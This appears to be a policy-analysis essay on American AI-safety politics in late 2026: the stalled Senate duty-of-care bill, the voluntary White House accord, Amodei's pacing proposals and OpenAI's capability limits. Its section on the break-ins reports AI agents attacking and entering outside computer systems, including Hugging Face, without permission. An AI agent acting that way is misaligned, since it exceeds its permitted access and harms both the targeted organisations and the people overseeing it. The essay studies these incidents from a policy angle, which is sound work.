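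OpenAI's record until the summer of 2026 is better explained by a wish for one mild rule and limited liability. It was willing to publish frameworks and pay for audits, but it also supported removing liability for a catastrophe, which could cost it much more. In a hypothetical case, a careless developer that had to pay $10 million for each of 100 deaths would owe $1 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a company that accepts the fine but wants to escape the damages is giving up very little.

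OpenAI's August request is harder to explain this way, because it included costly monitoring during training, which mild rules wouldn't require. OpenAI changed its position after its own models caused an embarrassing accident, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. But it didn't withdraw its support for limiting liability, so it may have come to want stricter rules without wanting to pay more when those rules fail.

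The House draft would free developers from some differing state laws but subject them to audits twice a year and much larger fines. Companies that mainly want uniform rules should accept that exchange, while those that mainly want mild rules should prefer to keep the state laws. Their responses to the draft could therefore help show which they want more.

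## Agent break-ins, calls to slow down and a voluntary accord (September to December 2026)

The House had not yet voted on the bills when the danger they addressed became a leading political issue. Between September and December 2026, the heads of the largest American developers called for slower progress, signed a pledge at the White House and proposed limits on their own models. If visible danger at home makes developers favour binding rules, they should have favoured them in these months.

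### What the break-ins cost

During 2026, AI agents from several American developers entered or attacked outside computer systems without permission. The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a large group of OpenAI's agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

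Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, so compensation alone would have cost OpenAI very little. The delays to its research hurt the company more. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

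Much of the cost was therefore lost time, and OpenAI chose to bear some of it. A less cautious developer could have kept training.

### The September calls to slow down

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He warned that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could become too fast for people to control. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

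Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, even though the break-in had done little damage. Nuclear operators came to see one another's accidents in a similar way only after Three Mile Island.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices from within. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies might need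 the government's permission to slow down together.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

Investors reacted badly to the calls for a slowdown. AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The US and Chinese governments were also hostile. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

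### The Senate's duty of care

Senators were already negotiating a bill when Amodei published his essay. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who had led the previous year's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. On 10 September it seemed they could introduce it the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

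Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* and its later report describe the main ideas under discussion:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test its models.
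- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as AI that helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon.

The Senate proposal would have let officials ask for evidence before anything went wrong, whereas victims usually enforce negligence law after an injury. The threat of losing a release could also influence a developer with too little money to be deterred by damages.

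The negotiators hadn't settled what "reasonable" meant. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and by mid-September they hadn't published any text (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A developer could therefore praise the idea of a federal law without accepting any particular duty.

A day after reporting that a bill was near, Semafor described new arguments over how far it should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 14 September Trump said that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

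### The White House accord

That same day, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

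ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the document's four layers of control, which work as follows:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and ensures that models don't enter computer systems in unintended ways.
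2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. It names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so a company can choose an undemanding auditor. Its only statement on future legislation is "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required them.

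Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave a reason to expect companies to keep it: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He expected them to police one another. Trump was using the argument from self-interest to defend a voluntary promise instead of a law.

Nuclear operators policed one another partly out of common interest, and partly because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had its own inspectors and the backing of a federal regulator. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not create a joint inspectorate or give anyone the power to punish a company that failed an audit.

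#### A way to avoid a law, or a first step towards one?

Eastland wrote that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules" as public concern grew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited Nvidia as an example of why technology billionaires couldn't reliably police themselves. She was responding to a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, not to an AI accident, but her objection applies to any promise that only the company enforces.

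The companies defend the accord by arguing that a promise can take effect sooner than a law. Amodei had argued in September that companies should set standards together while governments worked on rules, because legislation takes time and AI was moving quickly (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. The accord also changed the administration's position. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside safety assessments as "pseudoscience", but the president now endorsed them.

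In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a defence of the accord from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke such a public promise. State attorneys general could try the same approach, since their suits against OpenAI already rely heavily on its public statements about safety. But a regulator would have to show that the company had misled people, which the accord's loose wording would make difficult.

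The accord gave senators who disliked the Senate bill a reason to wait, whatever the companies intended. The timing alone doesn't show that they signed to stop the bill, because the talks were already in trouble.

### Amodei asks for a binding law

On 30 November, two months after signing the accord, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what a law should contain. He credited the accord with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, but wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes this line.

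His law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five parts:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third party would test models, and officials could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
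- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Once a model passed a set level of ability, officials could stop its training or use unless its safeguards had improved to match.

He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted to keep existing liability, so a developer that obeyed the new law would still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Keeping that liability is the opposite of the liability shield OpenAI had supported in Illinois. By the tests set out at the start, his position is better evidence for the claim than any general request for national standards.

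Amodei was still describing principles. He did not endorse the text of a bill or propose figures for the levels of ability. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that the leading developers would write rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" and keep others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this objection, but a company approaching the frontier would still face duties that the leaders helped design.

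#### The effect on competition with China

Amodei supported both these rules and tighter limits on China's access to American chips. Such limits could hold Chinese rivals back and so reduce the business that an American developer loses to them under a domestic rule. We would therefore expect a self-interested developer to support both policies, although someone concerned only with national security might also do so.

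He estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 60- to 90-day wait stopped all progress, it would use up about a sixth to a half of the lead over China. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models, but developers would have to wait again after each large advance.

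### Limits on how capable AI may become

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system designed to follow human intentions might be uncontrollable if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

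They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If the probability rose to one in two, perplexity would fall to 2, so a lower number means better predictions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had introduced the idea on 22 November. He accepted that perplexity was hard to compare between companies and did not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal gave governments no specific role.

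Amodei had welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but his colleague Jared Kaplan was more critical. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

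### Who acts alone, and who waits

Some of these steps took effect without any rival's agreement:

| Step | Company | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No |
| Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | OpenAI | No; the pause is over |
| Delay training the next model by at least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | No; it may extend the delay |
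| Keep a new frontier model out of research on its successor for 14 days, except safety work | Anthropic | No; a trial |
| Publish perplexity figures | OpenAI, then Anthropic | No |
| Four layers of control | The accord's six signatories | No, but nobody enforces them |
| Agreed limits on capability | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes, on other developers |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | Yes, on a law |

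Anthropic's two waiting periods closely fit the argument about shared rules. The company will wait 14 days on its own, but its chief executive would accept a wait four to six times as long if a law required the same of every American rival. OpenAI also cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, because a developer that pauses alone doesn't know whether its rivals are equally careful.

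Steps companies took alone are easy to reverse. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and in February Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. Thezvi adds that developers haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The six-week delay still looks like a serious competitive disadvantage, because it would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over a domestic rival three months behind. Google, which had signed the same accord, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

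### Why the companies moved

Fear of an accident explains the timing best. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons, and OpenAI asked California for stricter duties about a month after it happened. Anthropic says that no incident caused its six-week delay, but it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. These steps suggest that Anthropic thinks it could have a similar accident.

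Fear of lawsuits explains less. A developer worried mainly about liability would avoid saying publicly that its industry was moving too fast, especially after Florida's attorney general quoted OpenAI's requests for regulation against the company. It would also be unlikely to ask Congress to preserve victims' right to sue. Liability may still have influenced decisions inside the companies, such as how carefully to contain agents during tests.

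Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering, and some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for it. A reputation for caution might attract investors who fear a disaster. But the calls for a slowdown were followed by a worldwide fall in AI shares, which is a strange result for a marketing campaign to seek. The planned offering gave Anthropic reasons both to sound responsible and to avoid frightening the market, so it doesn't explain much by itself. (Some software companies' shares also fell on 30 November, but for a different reason: Amodei had said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.)

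Staff put pressure on the companies too. In the week before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei says hiring also adds pressure, because companies become much more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic for it.

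If he is right, competition for staff gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, one that doesn't depend on courts or customers. Thezvi worries, though, that candidates may mention safety partly to fit in at Anthropic. Competition for staff is also more likely to lead companies to adopt good practices than to support laws, since a practice that every company must follow no longer helps any of them recruit.

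Voters had more obvious influence on the president. Shortly before the accord, a Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Companies may also have expected a new Congress to regulate them. Both November proposals came after the Democrats had won, when developers had good reason to try to shape the coming law.

The remaining explanation is conviction. Amodei had warned about AI's dangers for years, and his September essay drew a public rebuke from Trump. A sincere belief that AI could cause a catastrophe would explain why he asked for rules that would burden his own company. But the other signatories faced the same visible danger, and the voluntary accord committed them to much less than such rules would. The break-ins made nearly all the leading developers more willing to accept outside checks, but the most detailed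 proposal for binding rules came from Anthropic, which had already opposed a liability shield and spent money on candidates who favoured regulation.

### The incoming Congress

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though some of them were probably concerned about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

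Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will serve in the new House. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group that plans to help write AI bills and investigate incidents.

The pending proposals differ in how much they would ask of developers:

- Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes.
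- Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems.
- A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack into computers. Trahan has a similar bill in the House.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it.

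In response to Amodei's second essay, Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Lawmakers haven't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A united Democratic party couldn't pass a safety law alone. It would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.
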